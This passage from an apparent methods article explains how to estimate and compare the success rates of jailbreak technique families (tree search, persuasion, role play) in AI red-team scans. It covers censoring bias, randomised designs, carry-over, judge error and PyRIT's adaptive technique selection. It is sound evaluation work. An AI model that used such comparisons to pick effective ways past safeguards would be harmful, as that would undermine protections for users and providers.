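The log does limit what B's stand-alone rate could be. B won 16 objectives, so its rate is at least 16%. It also failed on 54. The only unknown results are those on A's 30 objectives, and B could have won anything from none to all of them. Its stand-alone rate therefore lies between 16% and 46%. In general:

lowest possible rate = successes / all objectives

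highest possible rate = (successes + objectives with no verdict) / all objectives

The same formulas apply to every gap, whatever its cause. In the earlier five-objective log, B succeeded twice and had no verdict on two objectives, so its rate on those five is between 40% and 80%. A succeeded once and had one broken try, so its rate is between 20% and 40%. These limits hold only if there is no carry-over, and they don't include the uncertainty from the small sample.

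For the full A-first scan, A's rate is known to be 30%, but B's could be anywhere from 14 points lower to 16 points higher. The B-first log doesn't show which technique works better either, because B's rate is 40% and A's could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

A log in which A always goes first cannot prove that A is stronger. B might have succeeded on every objective that A achieved, in addition to its own, so B's highest possible rate is never below A's. The log can prove that B is stronger only if B has more first successes than A despite going second. This can happen when the gap is wide, as it was between tree search and persuasion in Franco's results for Opus 4.8.

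The width of the range equals the share of objectives on which earlier techniques succeeded, so the range is narrower for targets that resist most attacks. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Fable 5.1, so a log of runs that tried tree search first would give a range 8.8 points wide for persuasion's success rate. Persuasion's actual rate is 7.6%, so even that range would be too wide to rank the two techniques.

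*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) says that such bounds are wide and uninformative in general, and that any restriction that narrows them is untestable. But *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on individual characteristics overcome the problem Tsiatis identified, for some standard types of survival model.

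A characteristic that affects A but can't affect B is particularly useful. Suppose the operator cut A's query limit halfway through the scan, and A's chance of success on easy objectives fell from 60% to 30%. In the first half, B's rate lies between 16% and 46%, as before. In the second half, A succeeds on only 15% of objectives and B has the first success on 28%, so B's rate lies between 28% and 43%. If both halves contain a similar mix of objectives, B's rate must lie within both ranges, so it is between 28% and 43%.

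*Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses two characteristics of this kind, one for each cause, and assumes that the dependence between the causes follows a family of formulas with one adjustable number. Together these assumptions give exact rates instead of a range. The data can refute them, because different parts of the data may imply different strengths of dependence, but passing this test wouldn't prove them right. In the simpler version with bounds, two ranges that don't overlap would refute its assumptions.

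### Adjusting for difficulty

The most direct fix is to *stratify*, or estimate B's success rate separately for easy and hard objectives and then average the two rates, weighting each by that group's share of the full list. In the A-first scan, B succeeds on 16 of 20 easy objectives and none of 50 hard ones. Each group makes up half of the full list, so the estimate is half of 80%, or 40%, which is correct.

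Adjusting for difficulty by grouping objectives requires a difficulty label that doesn't come from the outcomes being analysed. Candidates include the harm category, the result of the plain request, or results from another model. The label also has to be very accurate. If it is wrong for one objective in five in each group, the estimate is only 28%, not much better than the unadjusted 23%. If it is wrong for one in ten, the estimate is 33%. Mislabelled easy objectives still leave the scan early when A succeeds on them, so some of the selection effect remains within each group.

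Most logs label harm categories, but these may capture only a small part of the differences. In Franco's data on Fable 5.1, adjusting for category raised the expected overlap between tree search and persuasion only slightly. Such an adjustment therefore may not remove the problem.

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same estimate. It weights each result by 1 divided by the probability that the objective would reach B. Of the 50 easy objectives, 20 reach B, a probability of 0.4, so each of those 20 counts as 2.5 objectives. Hard objectives always reach B, so each counts once. B's 16 wins become 40 and its 70 tries become 100, which again gives a success rate of 40%. Dumas and Stensrud mention this method for adjusting survival curves when treatment wasn't random.

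With a fixed schedule, the weights need the same difficulty labels as stratification and fail in the same way when the labels are poor. They are more useful when a tool chooses techniques at random with known probabilities. They can also make an estimate unstable. If A succeeded on 49 of the 50 easy objectives, B's result on the remaining one would be weighted to represent all 50.

When objectives have no difficulty label, an analyst can give each one a *random effect*, an unknown difficulty that follows an assumed distribution, and infer it from the outcomes. But a log with one try of A followed by one of B has too little information for this. It provides only two independent shares, 30% and 16%, and the model has three unknowns: the strength of A, the strength of B and the spread of difficulty.

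Repeated tries of A supply the missing information. Suppose the scan runs A up to three times before B, and A wins 30 objectives on the first try, 12 on the second and about five on the third. The drop from 30 to 12 means that A fails 40% of the time on objectives it can win. Its 30 first-try wins are therefore 60% of those objectives, so there must be 50 in total. About three of them remain when B starts, along with the 50 that A can't win. B wins 2.6 objectives on average, or about 80% of the remaining ones that A can win. Applying that 80% to all 50 would give B's correct stand-alone rate of 40% across the 100 objectives.

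That calculation assumes that the objectives A can't win are also impossible for B. If B had the same small chance on every objective, 2.6 wins in 53 tries would put its stand-alone rate at 5%. The repeated tries show how objectives differ in difficulty for A, but the analyst has to assume they differ in the same way for B. This may be reasonable for two techniques that use similar methods, but it is harder to defend for persuasion and text encoding. Even if the assumption were true, luck could change the estimate greatly because it depends on fewer than three expected wins.

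### Varying the overlap

A team that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate how the ranking changes with the overlap. Medical statisticians do something similar with *copulas*, formulas that combine two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017) cites work by Zheng and Klein and by Rivest and Wells that assumes a copula to estimate each risk. An analyst can repeat the calculation with different strengths of dependence to see how much the estimates change.

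If A and B each get one try, it is enough to know the share of A's 30 objectives that B would also have won.

| Share of A's objectives that B would also win | B's stand-alone rate | Comparison with A's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | A ahead by 14 points |
| 23% | 23% | A ahead by 7 points |
| 47% | 30% | Level |
| 80% | 40% | B ahead by 10 points |
| 100% | 46% | B ahead by 16 points |

B is the stronger technique if it would win more than 47% of the objectives that A won. B won 23% of the objectives that A failed to win, so the team needs to judge whether B would succeed at least twice as often on the ones A won. People who know the techniques may be able to judge this, but few would have an opinion about the parameters of a copula.

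Results from other pairs of techniques give little guidance on how often B would succeed where A did. In the PyRIT run, role play succeeded on none of the objectives where context compliance succeeded. Maple and colleagues tested two levels of scrambling. Of the requests that succeeded with the weaker level, about 25% also succeeded with the stronger level on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 83% on Qwen3-0.6B. These shares fall on both sides of 47%, even for the same two techniques on different targets, so the team would have to run B on at least some of the objectives where A succeeded.

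## Randomised designs that give a fair comparison

A team that is still planning its scan can avoid guessing how B would have done on the objectives where A succeeded. It can record a result for both techniques on every objective, or randomise which results are missing so that the gaps are unrelated to how hard the objectives are. Five designs do this, with different drawbacks. Each is applied to the invented scan of 100 objectives and should recover A's stand-alone rate of 30%, B's of 40% and, where possible, the overlap of 24%.

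### One random family per objective

The simplest design randomly assigns half of the objectives to A and half to B. Each objective gets one try, so one family's attempt cannot affect another's result. A wins 15 of its 50 and B wins 20 of its 50, so dividing wins by tries gives the correct 30% and 40%. This works because the two random halves have, on average, the same mix of easy and hard objectives. The scan takes only 100 tries, or 1,250 queries.

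The drawback is noise. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the gap between the two rates, it is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the true gap of ten. A would come out ahead in about one scan in eight. (All the standard errors here treat the objectives as a random sample from a larger pool.)

Some of this noise comes from uneven splits. If A happens to get 28 of the easy objectives and B only 22, their expected rates are 34% and 35%. Shuffling separately within each harm category prevents the unevenness that comes from differences between categories. The design also can't show the overlap, since no objective is tried with both families.

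### Every family on every objective

A full grid, like PyRIT's static scenario, runs both families on all 100 objectives regardless of the results. It takes 200 tries and 2,500 queries, and the team only has to count the wins. A succeeds on 30 objectives and B on 40, including 24 where both succeed.

The grid also reduces noise by more than the extra tries alone would. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends *paired* comparisons, which compare two scores question by question, because they add precision for free. For a single objective, the variance of the difference between B's result and A's is

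Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The two variances are 0.21 and 0.24. The covariance measures how much the families' successes fall on the same objectives. It equals the actual overlap minus the overlap expected under independence, or 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.21 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.21, and the standard error of the gap on 100 objectives is 4.6 points. With separate sets of 100 objectives for A and B, it would be 6.7 points.

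Counting objectives leads to the same conclusion. The 24 objectives on which both families succeed and the 54 on which neither does don't favour either family. Only the other 22 matter, and B succeeds on 16 of them while A succeeds on 6.

The grid attacks every objective twice, which takes extra attempts. If the first attempt affects the second, the results also depend on which family went first.

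### Random order with the usual stopping

A team can keep stopping at the first success if it randomises which family goes first. The balanced schedule used earlier to calculate hazards is an example, provided the team assigns objectives to the two halves at random.

| Order | First family's wins | Second family's wins | Won by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, 50 objectives | A wins 15 of 50 | B wins 8 of 35 | 23 |
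| B first, 50 objectives | B wins 20 of 50 | A wins 3 of 30 | 23 |

The first steps are equivalent to an experiment that gives each objective one random family. They yield stand-alone rates of 30% and 40%, which neither stopping nor carry-over can affect because no attempts come before them.

The later steps are needed for the overlap. Between them, the families win 46% of objectives. Adding the two stand-alone rates counts the shared objectives twice, so

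overlap = 30% + 40% − 46% = 24%

This method, known as inclusion and exclusion, works only if there is no carry-over and each objective can have both tries. Its estimate of the overlap is noisier than counting shared wins in a full grid, with a standard error of 6.3 points compared with 4.3.

The scan takes 165 tries and 2,100 queries. Comparing the families on first steps alone gives the same 9.5-point standard error as the 100-try design, but the later steps provide a second estimate of the gap. B adds eight wins on the 50 objectives where A went first, an added success rate of 16%, and A adds three on the 50 where B went first, or 6%. The difference is again ten points, but its standard error is only 6.2 because neither added rate includes the objectives that both families can break. Unlike the first-step comparison, this estimate relies on the assumption that there is no carry-over, meaning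 that the first family's try doesn't affect the second's result.

Both added rates are out of 50 objectives, not out of the 35 or 30 that reached a second try. Randomising the order doesn't stop easy objectives from dropping out after the first try. An analyst who pooled all tries would therefore get 18 wins in 80 for A (23%) and 28 in 85 for B (33%), each about seven points too low.

More families make first-step estimates much less precise. With ten families, each goes first on ten of the 100 objectives, so the estimate of a true 30% success rate has a standard error of 14 points.

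### Balanced orders that can reveal carry-over

With several families, random orders can put one family early more often than another. A *Latin square* prevents this with a set of orders in which every family appears once in each position. A *Williams square* also makes each family come directly after every other family equally often. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Williams's papers of 1949 and 1950 with showing that this balance makes estimates more precise. For four families, numbered 1 to 4, one such square is:

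| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The team randomly assigns 25 objectives to each order. Across the four orders, family 2 goes first once and directly follows each of the other families once. In a simpler Latin square that starts with 1, 2, 3, 4 and shifts every family one place in each new order, family 2 would directly follow family 1 in three of the four orders, so it would look weaker than it is if family 1 made the target more resistant to later attacks.

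According to *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), a Williams square exists for every even number of items. Because three is odd, three families need six orders instead of three. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of three software interfaces, used all six and gave each to two of its 12 participants. A red team with three families would want a number of objectives divisible by six, such as 96 or 102.

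*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented ten therapeutic frameworks to language models in ten orders. Every model received the same set of orders, so differences between models couldn't come from the order. The study also generated its plan from a fixed random seed. A red team that does the same can show that nobody changed the orders after seeing the results.

To reveal carry-over, the scan has to run every order to the end, even after a success. With two families, the orders are AB and BA, and the scan makes as many attempts as the full grid. B goes first on 50 objectives and second on the other 50, and without carry-over it should succeed on 40% in both positions. If it succeeds on 40% when first and 32% when second, selection can't explain the drop, because A's successes no longer remove objectives before B runs.

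The drop to 32% could still have another cause. Perhaps the second tries ran later, when the target had become more resistant to everything. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, describe a design that can tell the difference. It randomly gives each subject one of four sequences: AA, AB, BA or BB. For a red team, the carry-over effect on B is then

B's success rate at step 2 after A − B's success rate at step 2 after B

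Both rates come from the second step, so a general change over time affects them equally. If B succeeds 32% of the time after A and 40% after B, earlier tries with A lower B's success rate by eight percentage points more than earlier tries with B do. If B succeeds 32% of the time after either, the order of the families isn't the problem. The drawback is that half of the objectives get the same family twice.

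A scan of 100 objectives will often miss carry-over of this size. With 50 objectives in each of the two groups compared, the standard error is about ten points, larger than the eight-point effect. A scan that finds no carry-over is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, and preventing carry-over is safer.

Averaging over balanced orders doesn't always remove carry-over either. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) explains that researchers who rely on balanced orders usually assume carry-over is symmetric and so cancels out. Suppose each family lowers the other's success rate by eight points when it goes first. Averaged over both positions, A succeeds 26% of the time and B 36%, so the gap is still ten points. But if only B's rate is lowered, the averages are 30% and 36%, and the gap shrinks to six points. The first-step results are correct in both cases.

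### Continuing after a random sample of successes

The last design changes an ordinary scan the least. The team runs A first and normally stops when A succeeds, but it also tries B on a random sample of A's successes.

In the running example, A wins 30 objectives and the team continues on ten of them. All 30 are easy, so B wins eight of the ten. Each continued objective stands for three, because the team sampled one in three. B's eight wins therefore count as 24, and adding the 16 objectives that B won after A failed gives 40:

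B's stand-alone rate = (wins after A failed + wins in the sample ÷ share sampled) / all objectives

= (16 + 8 ÷ 1/3) / 100 = 40%

This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the team knows the probability because it chose it. The method doesn't need difficulty labels or any assumption that A and B are independent. Ten extra tries replace a range of 16% to 46% with a fairly noisy estimate. If B had succeeded in seven or nine of the ten, the estimate would have been 37% or 43%.

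The sample has to be random. An operator who continued only when A had succeeded quickly, perhaps because budget remained, would choose the easiest objectives and make B look too strong. One way to avoid this is to mark a random third of all objectives before the scan and run every family on those, even after one succeeds. In PyRIT, a team could use the exhaustive policy for the marked objectives and the default policy for the rest.

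Because B always follows A, any carry-over from A affects all of B's results. Randomising the order, as well as continuing past the first success on a sample of objectives, would give a success rate for B when it runs first, to compare with those results. With more than two families, the scan needs to run all the remaining families on the sampled objectives, or the later ones will still have missing results.

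| Design | Tries | Queries | Standard error of the gap | Source of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random family per objective | 100 | 1,250 | 9.5 points | Not available |
| Every family on every objective | 200 | 2,500 | 4.6 points | Direct count |
| Random order with stopping | 165 | 2,100 | 9.5 points from first steps, 6.2 from added rates | Inclusion and exclusion |
| Balanced orders, run to the end | 200 | 2,500 | 4.6 points | Direct count |
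| Continuing after a third of A's successes | 180 | 2,100 | 5.6 points | Weighted sample |

Continuing on a sample gives most of the full grid's precision with 20 fewer tries. The reduction is small here because only 30 objectives had a gap. It would be larger with many families, or with a first family that succeeds on most objectives.

### First events in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial counts only the first of several events. A heart trial, for example, may use a *composite endpoint*, which records whichever of death, stroke or heart attack comes first. Breaking these first events down by type can mislead in the same way as calculating each family's share of first successes.

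The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the RENAAL trial as an example in a 2017 draft guidance. The trial tested losartan, a blood pressure drug, in patients with kidney disease caused by diabetes. Its composite endpoint was the first of three events: a doubling of creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease, or death.

| End-stage kidney disease | Losartan, 751 patients | Placebo, 762 patients | Hazard ratio |
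|---|---|---|---|
| As the first event | 64 | 65 | 0.93 |
| At any time | 147 | 194 | 0.71 |

Counting only first events makes losartan look almost ineffective against end-stage kidney disease. It leaves out 212 of the 341 cases, all in patients whose creatinine had already doubled. When all the cases are counted, the drug appears to reduce the hazard by 29%.

An analysis can miss deaths in the same way. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* discusses EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of empagliflozin in about 6,000 patients with heart failure. The main analysis counted only each patient's first event, either a hospital stay for heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease. It left out 148 cardiovascular deaths, 32% of the total, because those patients had already been in hospital for heart failure, as well as 337 repeat stays.

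Regulators advise continued follow-up. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the final version of a 2017 draft, says it is also important to analyse all events of each type, including those that follow another event. FDA's draft *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends following all randomised patients for survival, even after they stop the treatment or start another.

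FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) uses the term *intercurrent event* for something that happens after treatment starts and affects later measurements or prevents them. Researchers who want to estimate a treatment's effect regardless of such an event should collect the outcome for everyone. Otherwise, they should weigh the value of further data against the drawbacks of collecting it. In a scan, technique A's success is an intercurrent event for technique B, so estimating B's stand-alone success rate means collecting B's result whether or not A succeeds.

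RENAAL shows that it isn't safe to assume that analysing only the first event will lead to much the same conclusion as a more complex analysis. The assumption may hold for many cancer trials. Tai, Wee and Machin (2011), in *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, say cancer researchers usually focus on the first event because a more complex analysis seldom changes the conclusion much.

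Patients' later events happen anyway, so researchers only have to record them. When a scan continues, B's result on objective 17 doesn't exist until someone runs that try. This is why a random sample makes sense for a scan, even though regulators ask researchers to follow every patient in a trial.

The other difference favours the red team, which can avoid carry-over by opening a new conversation. Doctors can't return a patient to the state before an event. The FDA draft from 2017 warns that a first event may lead doctors to change a patient's treatment, sometimes to the other treatment in the trial. Later events then reveal little about the original treatment, and only the first-event analysis is useful.

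### How many objectives a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often plan for 80% power and use a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, so the number of objectives has to satisfy

difference = 1.96 × (standard error if the families are equal) + 0.84 × (standard error if they differ as expected)

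Suppose the team wants to detect the difference between 30% and 40%, and gives each family its own *n* objectives. If the families were equally strong, both would win about 35%, and the standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / *n*), or 0.675/√*n*. With rates of 30% and 40%, it is √((0.21 + 0.24) / *n*), or 0.671/√*n*. Therefore

0.10 = (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671) / √*n* = 1.887 / √*n*

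This gives *n* = (1.887 / 0.10)², or about 356 objectives per family. The comparison needs 712 objectives and 712 tries.

In the paired design, both families attack the same *n* objectives, and only the 22% that exactly one of them wins affect the comparison. If those wins were evenly divided, the variance of the difference on one objective would be 0.22. With a true gap of ten points, it is 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21. Therefore

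0.10 = (1.96 × √0.22 + 0.84 × √0.21) / √*n* = 1.305 / √*n*

*n* is now about 170, so the comparison needs 340 tries, less than half as many as before. It also needs less than a quarter as many objectives, which matters if people have to write and check them.

The saving depends on the overlap.

| Overlap between A and B | Won by exactly one family | Objectives needed | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
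| 12% (independent) | 46% | 359 | 718 |
| 24% (running example) | 22% | 170 | 340 |
| 30% (A wins nothing that B can't) | 10% | 76 | 152 |

If the families' successes were independent, pairing would not reduce the number of tries needed, though it would still halve the number of objectives. A team that doesn't know the overlap can run a small pilot, or assume a low overlap to be safe.

Stopping early doesn't save tries here for a given power. Random order with stopping needs about 305 objectives and 500 tries if the team compares added rates. Continuing on a third of A's successes needs roughly 250 objectives and 450 tries. Each objective takes fewer tries than in a full grid, but the extra objectives needed outweigh the saving. A team that mainly wants to compare two families should therefore consider the full grid first. The other designs make more sense when the scan has to find vulnerabilities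 anyway and the comparison is a by-product.

Software for comparing language models can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, uses a formula for two separate proportions and can run simulations when both models tend to struggle with the same questions. The same methods work for two families and a list of objectives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives a sample-size formula, and recommends publishing the correlation between two sets of scores as well as the difference. For A and B, the correlation is 0.53, and a reader could work out the overlap from this and the two stand-alone rates.

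Comparing more families needs more objectives, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni method, described in the FDA's 2022 guidance, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. Four families make six pairs and so need six tests. The 1.96 in the formula above then becomes 2.64, and the paired comparison of 30% with 40% needs about 263 objectives instead of 170.

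### Preventing one try from affecting another

Designs that attack an objective more than once work best if every try starts from the same conditions. The team should open a new conversation for each try and turn off any memory the target keeps between conversations. If the provider restricts accounts that send many harmful requests, using separate accounts for each family would keep family A's tries from causing restrictions on family B's.

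The attacking model may have a memory too, since some techniques store what worked and reuse it. If B's attacker can read A's failed conversations, the scan measures B combined with information from A, rather than B alone. Waiting between tries doesn't erase the stored notes, so the team has to clear them. Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a *washout period*, so that the first can wear off, but Jiang and Ding note that carry-over can survive a washout when it comes from learning.

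If the attacker also uses what it remembers from objective 17 when it attacks objective 18, the two results aren't independent, and the order of the objectives affects them. To prevent this, the team can clear the memory before each objective. If learning is essential to the technique, the team can instead train each family's attacker on a separate set of objectives and freeze its memory before the scan.

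Carry-over can come from the judge even when every attack is isolated. Li and Ding gave three AI judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, each in a single conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals directly after a rejection, but 66.6% directly after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency, and for Claude the effect lasted for three proposals. If a red team's judge behaved like this and scored A's response and then B's in one conversation, A's success would make the judge less likely to count B's as a success, and the log would understate the overlap.

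Li and Ding show that shuffling the items and averaging their scores usually identifies the best single item, but can give a biased comparison between two groups of items, however many times the judge repeats the scoring. A shift in the judge's strictness changes the verdict on borderline items more than on clear ones, so it affects the groups differently if one has more borderline items. They recommend a statistical model that accounts for earlier verdicts. For a red team, it is simpler to have the judge score each response in its own conversation.

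The target can also change during a scan, because providers update models and filters without always announcing it. Suppose a team runs all of A's tries on Monday and all of B's on Thursday, and an update on Wednesday halves every technique's chance of success. A succeeds on 30% of its tries and B on 20%, which reverses their true ranking. *Blocking* by date avoids this. Each day, the team runs a random selection of objectives with both families in equal proportion. A and B then succeed on 30% and 40% of tries on Monday and 15% and 20% on Thursday, so B is ahead on both days and the update is easy to see. In a paired design, both tries on an objective should run on the same day, including the extra tries after A's successes, which a team might otherwise leave until the end.

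Randomisation doesn't equalise the families' budgets or correct for a judge that treats the families differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends giving the attacks the same number of responses and checking the judge's accuracy. In its tests, attacks using languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by a keyword search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a completely standardised experiment can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between techniques. If the judge missed a quarter of B's successes and none of A's, B would score 30%, the same as A, in all five designs. Having people check a random sample of verdicts from each family would help reveal such a difference.

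## When the tool learns which technique to try next

The randomised designs fix the order of techniques before any results come in, whereas PyRIT's adaptive scenario chooses each technique based on the results so far. This helps a team find vulnerabilities, but a technique's early scores then affect how often the tool tries it again, and so how much the team learns about it.

### PyRIT's selection rule

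Statisticians call this kind of choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. PyRIT uses a simple solution called *epsilon-greedy* selection. Microsoft explains that the tool starts with techniques it hasn't tried yet. After that, it picks a technique at random with probability epsilon, which is 0.2 by default, and otherwise picks the one with the highest observed success rate.

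The PyRIT contributor hannahwestra25 (2026), in *FEAT text adaptive scenario*, originally proposed a slightly different score. A technique with s successes in n tries would get

score = (s + 1) / (n + 1)

| Record | Observed success rate | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | None | 1.00 |
| 1 success in 1 try | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0 successes in 1 try | 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 successes in 10 tries | 30% | 0.36 |
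| 0 successes in 4 tries | 0% | 0.20 |

Under this formula, an untried technique ties with one that has never failed and scores higher than all the others. One failure halves its score to 0.50, which is still higher than the score of a technique that has succeeded in three of ten tries. With plain success rates, the same failure would rank it last.

During review, a reviewer pointed out that the tool would lose its counts between runs because it kept them in the program's working memory. The revised version reads results from PyRIT's database, either for the current run or for all runs, and chooses all the techniques for an objective in advance. Microsoft's documentation for version 0.14 describes the rule in words but gives no formula, so it's unclear whether the tool still adds 1 to the counts. A team that needs the exact rule can find it in the source code of the version it used.

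### How early luck shapes the record

The difference between the two scores matters most after a bad start. Suppose the tool chooses between A and B and makes only one try per objective, so stopping at the first success has no effect. B is the better technique, but there is an 18% chance that A's first try succeeds and B's first try fails.

If the tool uses plain success rates, B now has a rate of zero, and A's rate can never fall back to zero. The tool tries B again only when it picks B at random, which happens on 10% of objectives. Since B succeeds 40% of the time, its first success will take 25 objectives on average. With the proposed formula, B would have a score of 0.5, and A would fall below that after three failures in a row.

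Luck also affects how precisely the scan measures each technique. PyRIT's catalogue contained ten techniques when Microsoft ran its examples. With an epsilon of 0.2, the tool would pick the favourite first with probability 0.8 + 0.2/10, or 0.82, and each of the others with probability 0.02. If the favourite stays the same for 100 objectives, the tool tries it first on about 82 of them and each of the others first on about two. The standard error of the estimated success rate, based on those first attempts, is about five percentage points for a favourite with a true rate of 40%, but 32 points for another technique with a true rate of 30%.

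### Why the averages are usually too low

Besides being imprecise, the averages from an adaptive scan are usually too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove this downward bias for epsilon-greedy selection and several other common methods. The tool tries a technique less often after unlucky early results, so its average stays low, while a technique with lucky early results gets more tries, which pull its average back down towards the truth.

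Their smallest example has only three tries. The tool tries each technique once and then gives the third try to the one with the better result, or to the first technique if they tie. With A as the first technique and B as the second, there are four possible starts:

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | Third try | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
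| Success | Success | 12% | A | 65% | 100% |
| Success | Failure | 18% | A | 65% | 0% |
| Failure | Success | 28% | B | 0% | 70% |
| Failure | Failure | 42% | A | 15% | 0% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an average of 25.8% for A and 31.6% for B, although their true rates are 30% and 40%. The gap shrinks from ten points to 5.8. If ties went to B instead, the averages would be 23.7% and 36.4%, and the gap would grow to 12.7 points. Both averages are too low either way, but the tie-breaking rule determines whether the scan understates or overstates the gap.

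With epsilon-greedy selection, random picks eventually correct unlucky starts. Nie and colleagues found that the bias practically disappears in long runs, but many scans are short. In a simulation with five alternatives and an epsilon of 0.1, the average after 40 tries was too low by about a quarter of the standard deviation of a single result. Even with this bias, all five averages were too low in only 5% of simulated runs after 100 tries.

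Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(observed success rate, number of tries) / expected number of tries

The covariance is positive when techniques with better luck get more tries, so the bias is negative. The formula also suggests that a team that repeats a short scan many times, starting from an empty record each time, can correct this bias by adding up the wins and tries across all the scans instead of averaging the percentages. In the three-try example, A averages 0.516 wins and 1.72 tries per scan, and 0.516/1.72 gives the correct 30%.

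Shin and colleagues think Nie and colleagues' result misleads practitioners because it applies only to a technique chosen in advance and a scan of fixed length. Suppose a team keeps trying a technique on new objectives and ends the whole scan at the first success. If the technique's true rate is 30%, its observed rate will average 52%. Reporting only the best technique has a similar effect. If ten techniques all have a true rate of 30% and each gets ten tries, the best score will average about 53%. A published score for the best technique can therefore be too high, even when the scan underestimates each technique's rate on average.

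### A wrong ranking that confirms itself

Nie and colleagues assume that every try of a technique has the same chance of success. That isn't true when a scan makes several tries per objective, because later tries happen only on objectives where another technique has already failed. The order in which techniques are tried therefore distorts the tool's own records.

Suppose the tool can try twice on each of the 100 objectives and counts every try in its success rates, as hannahwestra25 originally proposed. With two techniques and an epsilon of 0.2, it tries the favourite first on 90 objectives and the other technique first on ten.

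| Favourite | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27.6 wins in 96 tries (29%) | 18.4 wins in 73 tries (25%) |
| B | 8.4 wins in 64 tries (13%) | 37.6 wins in 97 tries (39%) |

Whichever of A and B the tool favours at first stays ahead in its records, so the tool continues to favour it. Chance may still reverse the ranking early in the scan, but this becomes less likely as the counts grow. More data therefore tends to entrench a wrong ranking instead of correcting it. A tool that learned only from the first try on each objective would avoid the problem.

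### Weighting the first picks

The tool chooses the first technique for each objective before it knows how that objective will respond. An analyst who knows the probability of each choice can therefore correct for the tool's preferences with inverse-probability weighting. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, write the estimate in a form that amounts to

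stand-alone rate of k = (1/T) × sum of (1 / probability of picking k) over k's first-step successes

T is the number of objectives, and the probability is the tool's chance of picking the technique at the time it made the choice. The estimate is unbiased because it divides by T, which doesn't depend on the results. An ordinary average divides by the number of tries, which depends on them.

In the scan that favours A, the tool tries A first on 90 of the 100 objectives, and A succeeds on 27. Each success counts as 1/0.9, so together they count as 30, or 30% of the 100 objectives. The tool tries B first on the other ten, and B succeeds on four. Each of these counts as 1/0.1, or ten, so together they count as 40, or 40%. These are the correct stand-alone rates, even though A ranks first in the tool's own records. If the tool changed its favourite halfway through the scan, the weights would change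 at the same point.

However, B's estimate depends on about ten tries and has a standard error of 20 points. With ten techniques, the error is much larger. A success by any technique other than the favourite has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, so in a scan of 100 objectives a single success raises that technique's estimate by 50 percentage points, and three would give an impossible rate of 150%. The tool also has a 13% chance of never picking a particular one of these techniques first, in which case its estimate is zero. For a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 39 points, and reducing it to five would take about 6,000 objectives.

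In simulations by Nie and colleagues, weighting made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large as that of the biased averages. Hadad and colleagues describe a refinement that predicts the technique's success rate from earlier results and uses the weights only to correct that prediction. The estimate stays unbiased even if the prediction is poor. In the example with ten techniques, a perfect prediction would reduce the standard error only from 39 points to 32.

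Weighted estimates also need special confidence intervals, because their errors don't follow the usual bell curve. A technique that does badly at first by chance has few later results, each with a large weight, so extreme errors are more common than the curve predicts. Hadad and colleagues reduce the influence of results from periods when the tool rarely picked the technique. This gives valid intervals in large samples, but no method can make up for the missing data when the tool almost stops trying a technique. For tools that also base their choice on the kind of objective, *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) gives valid intervals as long as the chance of trying each technique never reaches zero.

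The start of a PyRIT scan doesn't meet that condition. Until the tool has tried every technique, it must choose an untried one, so a technique it has already tried has no chance of going first. The analyst should start the weighted calculation, and the count of objectives T, only after this phase ends.

### What the log must contain

To use these weights, an analyst needs the probability that each technique goes first on each objective. Knowing whether a pick was random isn't enough, because the favourite can also be picked at random. Its probability of going first is 0.82 whether or not the pick was random, so its weight should be the same.

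Microsoft says PyRIT stores details of every try, including the technique and outcome, but doesn't mention selection probabilities. An analyst can reconstruct them from epsilon, the scoring formula, the rule for ties, the techniques available for each objective and the results the tool had when it chose. If objectives run in parallel, those results don't include tries still in progress.

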